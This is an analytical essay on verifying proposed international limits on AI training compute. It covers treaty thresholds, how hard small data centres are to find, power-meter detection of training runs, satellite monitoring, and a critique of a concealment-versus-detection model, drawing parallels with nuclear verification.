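To train a model, a developer runs a vast amount of text and other data through it and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The total number of simple arithmetic operations this takes is the run's compute. One chip would take far too long, so developers split the work across thousands. The chips usually all calculate for a fraction of a second, exchange results and start again, so developers put them close together and link them with fast cables.

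Almost all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, which the site has to remove. By the figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, or a kilowatt per chip. The facility draws fifty times as much power as Habib's centrifuge plant for one weapon a year.

Companies use many kinds of AI chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, one H100-equivalent is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, the H100's theoretical peak.

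Governments have used compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, called the size of a training run a proxy for risk. They thought an ideal agreement might instead require developers to show that their systems were safe, but considered the science of AI safety too immature for this.

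Compute is a practical proxy for dangerous abilities partly because inspectors can measure it during a training run, by counting chips and hours, before there is a model to test. It also measures the amount of work regardless of which machine did it, as the separative work unit does in uranium enrichment.

### What the treaty proposals would ban

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set compute thresholds. These four are Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, a "pause button" plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and a draft treaty against superintelligence by Scher and colleagues, all from 2025.

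The thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. To see what inspectors would have to find under each, suppose that a violator wants to finish a banned training run in 90 days and gets a third of the chips' peak speed. One H100 would then perform about 5 × 10^21 operations. The last column of the table uses these assumptions and a power draw of one kilowatt per chip.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring above | Smallest site that could break the ban in 90 days |
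|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 operations | 10^25 | About 200,000 H100s, 200 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | About 200,000 H100s, 200 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | About 2,000 H100s, 2 MW |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | About 200 H100s, 200 kW |

Under the strictest ban, inspectors would be looking for a site with the same power draw as Habib's centrifuge plant.

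A violator willing to train more slowly could use an even smaller site. Scher and colleagues propose starting monitoring at 16 H100s. Running at peak speed, 16 of these chips would take about a year to perform 10^24 operations.

Two of the proposals also cap the speed of any one cluster. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters faster than 10^19 operations a second, equal to about 5,000 H100s, and Aguirre would ban those faster than 10^20. A cluster at the lower cap would need more than three years at peak speed to reach 10^27 operations, so a violator would have to either build a forbidden cluster or risk detection for years.

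### Which signs disappear as a site shrinks

Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips within the monitoring system, and finding chips that are already outside it. They concluded that the first two stay workable as the threshold falls, partly because so few companies can make advanced chips. The search for hidden sites becomes unworkable, and they examined how this happens for sites of four sizes.

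A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 megawatts and normally appears in public permits, company announcements and local news. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) generally includes American sites of about this size or larger, and Epoch finds smaller ones harder to locate.

A data centre with 10,000 chips leaves less public evidence than a larger one because it employs fewer people and attracts less attention. Its power use is also less distinctive. The electricity company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also draw power around the clock, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States government has identified 137.

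The cooling equipment still reveals such a site. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but removing 10 megawatts of heat usually takes tall cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

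A data centre with 1,000 AI chips draws about 1 megawatt. Cooling towers are economic only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so a site this small uses air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that sit on a roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have the same boxes.

A 100-kilowatt data centre has no distinctive cooling equipment. It fits in a 12-metre container, with outdoor units like those of an ordinary air conditioner. About 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning of this kind. The electrical load is not unusual either, since the United States has millions of commercial customers of similar size.

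Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building, and both need permission to fly overhead. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions work only close to the building, which is also true at centrifuge plants.

The main evidence that satellites cannot detect data centres smaller than 10 megawatts comes from a classifier built by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

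Even a classifier that found half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The four misses are therefore good evidence that the classifier performs worse on small sites, but they do not prove that it would find none. The known sites in the test are also of little use for estimating how many innocent buildings it would flag across a whole country, which largely determines how often an alarm is right. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledged that their limit was based on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies might do better.

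Cooling is not a perfect sign at large sites either. Epoch's analysts also look for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet a site with these buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

All these limits assume that the owner is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that outsiders cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They described this as the least studied part of their analysis. Even a site at the bottom of the range would have about five times the computing power needed to break a 10^25 ban in 90 days.

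### How much of the world's AI computing power has been located

Another way to estimate what could be hidden is to add up all the AI chips ever sold and subtract those whose location or owner is known. Koopmanschap and Barten did this with Epoch's data. They reported that Epoch had located facilities housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips and had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China. The rest belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

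The 15 per cent figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, was already out of date. That figure covered 13 American sites with 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of a world total of about 15 million. By 31 March 2026, Epoch had located 5.2 million of 20.2 million, or 26 per cent, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. In September, Epoch put the share at 44 per cent, across 86 sites.

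On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79, and its database had 96 sites with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts for computing equipment.

The computing power that Epoch had not located may have grown anyway, because the world total was rising fast. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of Epoch's estimates, reports that the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March would have become roughly 38 million by December. If Epoch had located 46 per cent of that, about 20 million would have remained unlocated, compared with 15 million in March. The wide confidence interval allows a range of 8 to 27 million.

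Most of these chips are not really hidden. Epoch is a small organisation that relies on public sources, focuses on the largest sites and mostly covers the United States. It also has a good idea of who owns most of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5 per cent. Epoch's ownership data stop at that date, so the figure of 15.7 million has no direct update.

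Koopmanschap and Barten expected that analysts could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips with more work, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They took this figure as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. The bound is loose, since it would allow a secret site almost as large as Colossus 2. Nobody thinks such a site exists, because one that large would be detectable in other ways.

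The bound is more worrying for small sites. A cluster of 2,000 H100-equivalents, enough to break a 10^25 ban in 90 days, would be about one part in 20,000 of the estimated world total in December. A chip count that is uncertain by several per cent could not reveal that such a cluster was missing, just as inspectors' accounts of uranium and plutonium are too imprecise to reveal a few missing warheads. Epoch's figures for China also exclude smuggled chips, and it cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia chips there in 2024.

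Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal what it is used for, because cloud companies rent out their chips. Epoch often cannot tell who is using a site it has located.

### The compute needed for a given capability falls

Uranium enrichment became easier to hide because engineers built better machines, but the separative work needed for a weapon stayed the same. In AI, the machines improve and developers also reduce the computation that a given capability requires.

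Developers use better training methods, model designs and data to reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that this compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Their estimate covers only the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out gains from later teaching models to reason or use tools, so the compute needed for some practical skills may have fallen faster.

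Chips are improving as well. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If both trends describe the same sites, computing power per watt doubles every

1 / (1/7 − 1/10) ≈ 23 months

An earlier dataset gives a similar result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months and their power needs every 13, which implies that performance per watt doubled about every 29 months.

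The two kinds of progress multiply, so with compute needs halving every eight months and efficiency doubling every 23, the power needed to reach a given capability in a fixed time halves about every six months. A capability that takes a 100-megawatt site today would need 10 megawatts after about 20 months and 1 megawatt after about 40. By Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, the site would no longer have cooling towers by then. The first tenfold drop would take about 14 months if compute needs halved every five months, and about 29 months if they halved every 14.

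Developers can also spread a training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warned that advances in distributed training could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Forty such groups would have the 200,000 H100s needed to break a 10^27-operation ban in 90 days, if they worked as efficiently as one large cluster. Each group would draw only about 5 megawatts.

Splitting the training run gives outsiders more sites to find, as dividing an enrichment programme does. The owner would still have to buy 200,000 chips and staff forty sites. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless expected tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for data centres, partly because of distributed training.

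### Released weights

Running a trained model takes far less equipment than training it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up about 35 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good desktop computer. A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight H100s, which draws about 10 kilowatts. If the developer publishes the weights, or somebody steals them, anyone with such a machine can run the model, and no outside observer could identify the machine by its heat or power use.

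Published weights resemble Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium in that most of the work is already done. A user can adapt the model with comparatively little further training. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty therefore bans such training above 10^23 operations, a tenth of its limit for a full run. Under the same assumptions as before, about 20 H100s could exceed that limit in 90 days.

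Model weights are harder to control than uranium in one respect. They can be copied any number of times, so finding one copy does little to limit the rest, whereas Iran's uranium is in one set of containers and a bomb uses it up.

Someone who wanted to run millions of copies of a model together would still need a big data centre, because one server can handle only a limited number of tasks at once. But the size required is also falling. Epoch rates chips by how many AI agents, programs that work through long tasks, they could serve at the same time. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of the older H200, a much larger gain than its peak speed suggests. The total capacity of all AI chips sold rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their total peak speed rose 2.6-fold. These figures are calculated, and when Epoch tested the GB300 on a real model, Kimi K3,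 the chip achieved about half the predicted rate.

H100-equivalents measure peak speed, so they understate how much work a small site with new chips could do. A treaty that counted only H100-equivalents would treat two sites as equal even if one could run several times as many agents.

### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Suppose that a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 operations because its drafters believe that a dangerous capability takes ten times as many, 10^26. The ban gives them a tenfold margin. If the compute needed for the capability halves every eight months, the margin is gone when

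10^26 × 2^(−t/8) = 10^25, so t = 8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

The margin would last about 17 months if the halving time were five months, and about 47 months if it were 14. After that, a developer could reach the dangerous capability without breaking the treaty.

The drafters could choose 10^24 instead, which would give a hundredfold margin that lasts about 53 months. But the smallest site that could break the ban in 90 days would shrink from 2,000 H100s using 2 megawatts to 200 H100s using 200 kilowatts. Each extra 27 months of protection makes the sites inspectors have to find ten times smaller.

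They could also start with a high threshold and lower it on a schedule. Inspectors would then have time to improve their methods as the sites they had to find gradually shrank, but those sites would end up just as small.

The example assumes that progress continues at its past rate. A treaty that restricted AI research might slow progress, so any threshold would last longer. Koopmanschap and Barten did not estimate the size of this effect and left it to future work. The example also assumes that the drafters know how much compute a dangerous capability takes, but nobody knows this precisely. If the true figure were 3 × 10^25, the margin under the 10^25 ban would last only about 13 months.

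### Frontier sites keep growing

Developers have used these savings to train more capable models rather than to build smaller sites. The largest training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year when *Trends in AI Supercomputers* was published. The largest planned site in Epoch's data, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment when finished in 2028, more than twice the capacity of any site operating in November 2026.

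Independent analysts have found large data centres without special access. After *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers scanned satellite images of the area and noticed a large patch of newly cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking at a Meta site in Ohio.

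Outsiders can also estimate the size of the data centres they find. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, power estimates from six sources, including cooling equipment, substations and gas turbines, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. In a November 2026 report, Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, 7 per cent as much as Colossus 2.

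This is strong evidence that outsiders could spot anyone who openly tried to match the most capable models. It is weaker evidence that they could catch people breaking a ban, because companies now building large sites have little reason to hide them and often advertise them. Scher and Thiergart expected an agreement against large training runs to push violators towards covert, highly distributed work.

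The largest training runs can keep growing while older capabilities take less and less compute to reproduce. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.8-fold, then a year after a record-breaking run, somebody could match its result with about a thirteenth of the compute of the newest record. After two years, it would take about 1/160 of the newest record's compute. A government that fears only the most advanced systems of the day can therefore count on them needing large, visible sites for some time, but if it fears a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, the sites it needs to detect could be smaller every year.

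As the AI industry expands, small hidden data centres may become harder to find, because more lawful buildings will have the size and equipment to house a forbidden training run and could be mistaken for one that does.

### Detecting training with a power meter

Once inspectors know about a data centre, they must still find out whether it is training a model or only running finished ones. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) proposed doing this with a meter on the building's power cable. Inspectors would not have to trust the operator, because they would own the meter and it would sit outside the computers.

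The method relies on regular swings in power use during training. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. The power use of a data centre answering users' requests also fluctuates, but not in a regular cycle. Training therefore produces a narrow peak in a graph of how strongly the power varies at each frequency.

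The peak's frequency shifts, however, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheating part or a congested cable slows the whole cycle. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency works well while the rhythm is constant, but when the rhythm drifted moderately, the better of two such tests detected only 23 per cent of training runs.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how far each frequency stands out in each piece. A program then looks for the path through the pieces that stays on the strongest frequencies without jumping about. Each path gets the score

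average strength along the path − penalty for each change of frequency

A real training run produces a high score because its peak moves gradually. Random fluctuations may produce a strong frequency in one piece, but not a connected path through all of them.

In simulations with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, this method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, even when the rhythm drifted widely. The meter only has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent.

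An operator who knows about the meter can try to disguise the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight general ways of doing so, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle did much to defeat the tracker. The most effective version hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows.

A training run spans many five-minute windows, so inspectors get many chances to detect it. They cannot act on the first alarm, because a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per window would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows and set a limit of about one false alarm per thousand days at such a site. After 24 hours, this method had caught 87 per cent of the runs that used the most effective disguise. For most of the rest, the evidence did not build up over time, so longer observation would not have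 helped.

Disguise also made training less efficient. In small experiments with a model of 30 million weights, the most effective disguise needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result. Another needed 267 per cent more, and the meter detected every run that used it, all within six hours. The extra compute needed may be different for models thousands of times larger, and Kimpson and colleagues did not test every possible disguise.

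An overhead of 93 per cent means that the operator needs nearly twice as many chips or nearly twice as much time, and either makes detection more likely. But if the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months, that progress offsets the overhead in under eight months, so the overhead delays a violator without putting the capability out of reach.

The results also depend on simulated data, because companies treat real power records from large sites as confidential. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their simulation on published measurements, but had to design the ordinary-use part themselves. They also left out energy storage, which some sites may install to protect the electricity grid and which could smooth the signal away. Inspectors might respond by putting a second meter closer to the chips. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also set off the detector,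 so an alarm would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove a violation.

Measurements on real chips give some support. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe on a single chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, and disguising the work reduced the chip's output by 28 to 69 per cent. The probe took millions of readings a second from inside the server, and governments may refuse to grant that access.

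A meter on the building's electricity supply is less intrusive, but inspectors can install one only if they have already found the site and its owner lets them in. Metering could reveal forbidden training at a declared data centre, and so push violators to undeclared sites, where inspectors would again depend on satellites, purchase records and informants.

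## Whether better sensors can keep up

Analysts searching for undeclared sites have far better tools than they did when Iraq was hiding its calutrons. If sensors improve as fast as facilities shrink, a small plant today may be no harder to find than a large one was a generation ago.

### More pictures and software to search them

The first civilian Earth observation satellite, launched in 1972, took pictures with pixels 80 metres across. Pixels in commercial images shrank to one metre in 1999 and about 30 centimetres in 2014. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) concluded that finer detail was no longer critical and that the bigger change was in how often satellites pass overhead. Companies can now launch large numbers of small, cheap satellites, which together photograph the whole planet every day.

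Radar satellites, which send out radio waves and record the echoes, can take pictures at night and through most clouds. In 2021, companies in Germany, Finland and the United States were selling radar images that showed details as small as 25 to 30 centimetres.

Thermal imaging had improved much less. Commercial thermal sensors in 2021 had pixels 90 to 120 metres across. Images that coarse can show a running reactor but not a small centrifuge plant. Glaser and Niemeyer expected nothing sharper soon, but Allison and Herzog were more hopeful in 2025 and listed new thermal satellites among the gains for detection.

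Satellites now take too many pictures for people to examine. James Crawford, founder of the image-analysis company Orbital Insight, once estimated that looking at the whole Earth every day would take 8 million analysts, according to Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory*. His company's software counted vehicles in 84 satellite images of Iran's Natanz site from 2018 to 2021. Stanford researchers used the counts to follow the construction of an underground hall they could not see. They dated the start of work to a two-week period in 2020 and found that the number of vehicles there grew ninefold within three months.

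The researchers already knew where Natanz was, but software that has to find new sites needs examples to learn from, and few exist for the most secret facilities. Glaser and Niemeyer pointed out that the world has few warhead storage sites and that these share no obvious visual features. Uranium mines are easier to search for. In one study, researchers used the waste heaps at North Korea's only known uranium mine as a template and had a program look for similar material elsewhere in the country. But a mine that dissolves uranium underground and pumps it out leaves no waste heaps, and a small one could supply a small weapons programme.

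Software has also made trade records searchable, and NTI used it to find 50 leads in four million records. A trade record can point to a small plant as easily as to a large one if the plant's owner bought something distinctive.

### Missile silos in the Chinese desert

The best-known discovery by independent analysts came in the summer of 2021, when Lewis and Eveleth (2021) reported in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that China was building 120 silos for intercontinental missiles near Yumen, in the north-west. Eveleth had found them in images with three-metre pixels from the American company Planet, which photographed the area almost daily. The silo field covers an estimated 800 to 1,800 square kilometres. A single high-resolution image covers only about 80, and Lewis and Eveleth thought nobody could have found the field with such images alone.

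Within weeks, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, 380 km away. The Federation's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reports that construction had begun less than five months earlier and that the layout suggested about 110 silos. In August, a US Air Force research institute described a third field in Inner Mongolia, where images showed at least 29 silos, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*.

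The analysts saw not the silos themselves but the inflatable domes over the building work, which look like winter tennis court covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* puts the most common type at 4,125 square metres, or about 460 pixels in Planet's images. The domes stood about three kilometres apart in a regular grid, so analysts could recognise the layout as well as the domes. Some wind farms had similar but tighter spacing, and sharper images ruled them out.

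Analysts also had a distinctive shape to search for because of a short state television clip of a military exercise. Hans Kristensen, a colleague of Korda's, had earlier used the clip to find a missile training area in China where the same domes covered new silos, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York.

Even so, Lewis and Eveleth initially thought that work at Yumen had begun after February 2021, then found from older images that it had begun in March 2020. They had probably overlooked the first structures there, which were 11 solid, garage-like shelters. If these matched similar shelters at other Chinese sites, each covered about 2,100 square metres, half the area of a dome.

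A centrifuge plant that makes enough material for one bomb a year would, at Habib's figure of 500 square metres, cover about 56 pixels in Planet's images and more than 5,000 in the sharpest commercial ones. The best satellites would therefore show it in more detail than Eveleth had when he found the silos. But there would be only one such building, and its roof would look like any other. Better cameras have done little to solve this problem, which also limits the search for small data centres.

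China may not have tried very hard to hide the silos either. Lewis suspected that it was building more silos than missiles, so that an attacker would not know which ones held missiles. A government with that plan has little reason to keep the silos secret, because it wants an enemy to waste weapons on the empty ones. The United States considered a similar scheme in the late 1970s, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles.

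### Smaller and buried sites

Smaller launchers at the training area where Kristensen had found the domes took longer to come to public attention. They are much smaller than the silos for intercontinental missiles. Construction began in late 2022, and images from that December showed the main structures nearly complete. In July 2026, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA described a report on the launchers by Eli Tirk, of the same US Air Force institute. Other analysts may have noticed them and published nothing, but a gap of more than three years at a site that specialists watch closely is consistent with smaller launchers being harder to detect.

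Satellite images can show that an underground site exists without showing what it is for. In Bermudez (2026), *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, CSIS researchers found more construction in 2026 than in any earlier year at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. They could not confirm an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into it, according to Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran's deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). They thought the site was not enriching uranium, because certain signs of activity were missing, but this is fairly weak evidence, since a running centrifuge plant gives off few signs.

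Ynetnews' *Satellite images reveal renewed activity at nuclear site Israel struck in Iran* (2026) reports that Israel exposed and bombed a complex in north-east Tehran where, Israel says, scientists secretly worked on a key weapon component. The Institute for Science and International Security then used images from September and October 2026 to follow the clean-up and the return of traffic. Independent analysts could monitor the complex well once Israel had revealed its location.

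### Who controls the pictures

Independent analysts can use commercial images only while companies are willing to sell them. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, the satellite company Planet delayed new images of the Gulf states by four days, and then images of Iran and the wider region by two weeks. Planet called this its own decision, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April it began withholding the region's images indefinitely, citing a request from the US government, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

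Planet had restored access by July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but Washington applied new pressure in November, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported on 30 November that companies were withholding images at Washington's request.

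A two-week delay would hardly matter in a search for a building that takes months to construct, but an indefinite halt would end the near-daily coverage that revealed the silo fields. Analysts could turn to companies in other countries, though those companies answer to their own governments.

### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of the competition between hiding and detecting nuclear programmes. It gives one score to technologies that help a state build a weapon unnoticed, such as 3D printing, design software and AI that can stand in for experts. It gives another to technologies that help outsiders detect the work.

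The concealment score, P, starts at 20 and rises smoothly along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits on production:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5 × e^(−gt))

Here t is time in years and g is the speed of progress. In the baseline, g is 0.23, a doubling time of about three years.

The detection score, D, starts at 50 and rises in steps, to 55 in year 3 and 59 in year 7. Allison and Herzog chose steps because past improvements in detection, such as the Additional Protocol, came in bursts after crises. They expect companies to keep improving the tools that help concealment because those tools have paying customers, while detectors remain custom-built and underfunded.

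The difference between the scores, P − D, is the Relative Advantage Index, or RAI. It is negative while detection leads, and it sets the chance that outsiders detect an attempt:

Pr(detection) = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

Monitoring has about a 98 per cent chance of uncovering the work if detection leads by 10 points, and about a 12 per cent chance if concealment leads by 10. The chance never falls below 10 per cent, because Allison and Herzog assume that monitoring always has some chance of success.

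The model then assumes that states make 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every 20 years worldwide. The expected number that go undetected in ten years is

R = ∫ 0.05 × [1 − Pr(detection)] dt, from t = 0 to t = 10

In the baseline, which Allison and Herzog call "Limited AI", R is 0.17, or a 16 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt. R rises to 0.26 with "Disruptive AI", where concealment technology doubles about every two years. With "Transformative AI", where it doubles every seven months, R is 0.40, or a 33 per cent chance.

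They also modelled a large early investment in detection, which adds 12 points in year 1 and 10 points each in years 3 and 6. It also makes the chance of detection respond more sharply to the gap. The investment cuts R almost to zero in the baseline and halves it to 0.13 with Disruptive AI. With Transformative AI, it barely lowers R, which is still 0.39.

In a further version of the model, more governments make attempts once concealment is far ahead, and the rate of attempts can rise to four times its starting value. This leaves R unchanged in the baseline but raises it to 0.36 with Disruptive AI and 1.44 with Transformative AI. The early investment then looks more useful with Transformative AI, the fastest case, because it lowers R from 1.44 to 0.90.

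### The crossover date drives the answer

A shortcut that Allison and Herzog do not use reproduces their main results. The chance of detection falls so steeply around the point where the scores are equal that it works almost like a switch. Before concealment overtakes detection, outsiders catch nearly every attempt. Afterwards, they catch about 10 per cent. R is therefore close to

0.05 attempts a year × 0.9 × years remaining after the crossover

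In the baseline, the crossover comes at about year 6.3, which leaves 3.7 years, and 0.045 × 3.7 is 0.17.

| AI progress | Early investment | Crossover (year) | Shortcut | Published R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | No | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive | No | 4.4 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Transformative | No | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Limited | Yes | 10.3 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive | Yes | 7.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
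| Transformative | Yes | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The shortcut also shows that R cannot exceed about 0.45 unless the rate of attempts rises, because the model allows only half an attempt per decade in total. R for transformative AI is close to that limit because concealment stays ahead of detection for almost the whole period.

The table shows why the investment seems to work so well in the baseline. By Allison and Herzog's own formula, the crossover comes in year 10.3 with the investment, just after the modelled decade ends. They wrote that detection stays ahead for the decade and that the crossover never comes. Over 15 years, with no further upgrades, R would be about 0.21 with the investment and 0.39 without it, a reduction of about half instead of the published 98 per cent.

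The published formulas also contain a mistake. The first version of the detection formula omits the 10 per cent minimum and has the opposite sign in its exponent, so detection would become more likely as concealment pulled further ahead. With that version, R would be about 0.3 in the baseline and would fall to about 0.05 with Transformative AI, which would mean that faster progress in concealment made the world safer. Only the later formula, given above, fits the published results.

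### Where the numbers come from

Allison and Herzog chose the starting scores of 20 and 50 to reflect a general view that detection is ahead today, but nobody has measured either score. They describe the model as a way to structure thinking, not to predict. They based the speeds of progress on the spread of 3D printing, the growth in transistor counts and the pace of AI development, none of which measures how much easier it has become to hide a weapons programme.

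They also wrote that their results barely change if the starting gap between the scores is 20 per cent larger or smaller, but this seems inconsistent with their formulas. If concealment starts at 26 instead of 20, the crossover moves to about year 4.9 and R rises to 0.23. If it starts at 14, the crossover moves to year 8.7 and R falls to 0.06. R therefore varies almost fourfold when this invented number moves six points up or down, a wider range than the one between Limited and Transformative AI.

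The slope of 0.4 is also poorly supported. Allison and Herzog chose it to match the IAEA's 90 per cent target, but that target covers only declared sites, and the model is about secret ones. The slope also makes the chance of detection almost exactly 100 per cent at the model's starting gap of 30 points, and the chance falls to 90 per cent only when detection's lead shrinks to about five points.

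Two main estimates support the rate of 0.05 attempts a year. About ten advanced states could build a weapon but have not, and a 0.5 per cent yearly chance for each gives 0.05. Outsiders also uncovered four secret programmes between 1991 and 2024, and leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. But this second estimate includes only programmes that outsiders discovered. If they found only half of all programmes, the true rate would be about 0.12, and every value of R in the table would more than double.

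### What the model can show

The model cannot show whether sensors will keep up, because its assumptions guarantee that concealment eventually overtakes detection and leave only the timing open. Concealment can rise to 120, while detection stops at 59, or at 82 with the large investment.

The assumption that detection improves only in steps after a crisis is also doubtful for satellites, because commercial demand has driven much of their recent improvement, as it has driven AI and 3D printing. The assumption fits the search for small centrifuge plants better. Sharper and more frequent pictures have helped little there, and wide-area air sampling is still waiting for approval.

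The model uses a single detection score and has no variable for a facility's size, so it cannot represent the fact that the same satellites that exposed 120 domes in a desert would probably overlook one ordinary-looking building. It also leaves out how long a programme runs. Each attempt has one chance of being detected, set by the scores when it occurs, so in the model a ten-year programme is no more likely to be found than one that lasts a month.

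If detection really does collapse once concealment pulls ahead, the model suggests that a sensor upgrade can delay that crossover by years if it arrives beforehand, but may do almost nothing if it arrives afterward. Upgrading sooner may still not be enough. With Transformative AI and no large investment, bringing the first ordinary upgrade forward from year 3 to year 1 would delay the crossover by only about seven weeks.

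The 10 per cent minimum matters more than it first appears. In the fastest case, raising it to 15 per cent would cut R by only about 6 per cent under Allison and Herzog's formula, although they reported that it would halve R. But with Transformative AI and a constant rate of attempts, raising the minimum from 10 to about 13 per cent would lower R by as much as all the early investment in detection. Raising it to 50 per cent would cut R from 0.40 to about 0.22. The minimum represents whatever could still expose a programme once sensors could no longer detect it, probably an informant or a supplier's records.

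## Controls that do not depend on finding the facility

Under Allison and Herzog's assumptions, outsiders would miss about nine in ten secret programmes once concealment was far ahead of detection. Governments that expect this can control something every programme needs, negotiate the right to inspect buildings, give other states less reason to want the capability, watch individuals much more closely, or build defences that limit the damage.

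### Scarce inputs

Even a facility too small to find needs supplies. Controls on an input work best if few suppliers make it, if the authorities know where the existing stock is, and if it is hard to replace. AI chips have the fewest suppliers, nuclear material is the hardest to replace, and synthetic DNA meets all three conditions poorly.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
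| **Suppliers** | Potentially many, since most states could build centrifuges | A handful of firms | Many companies, plus machines that laboratories own |
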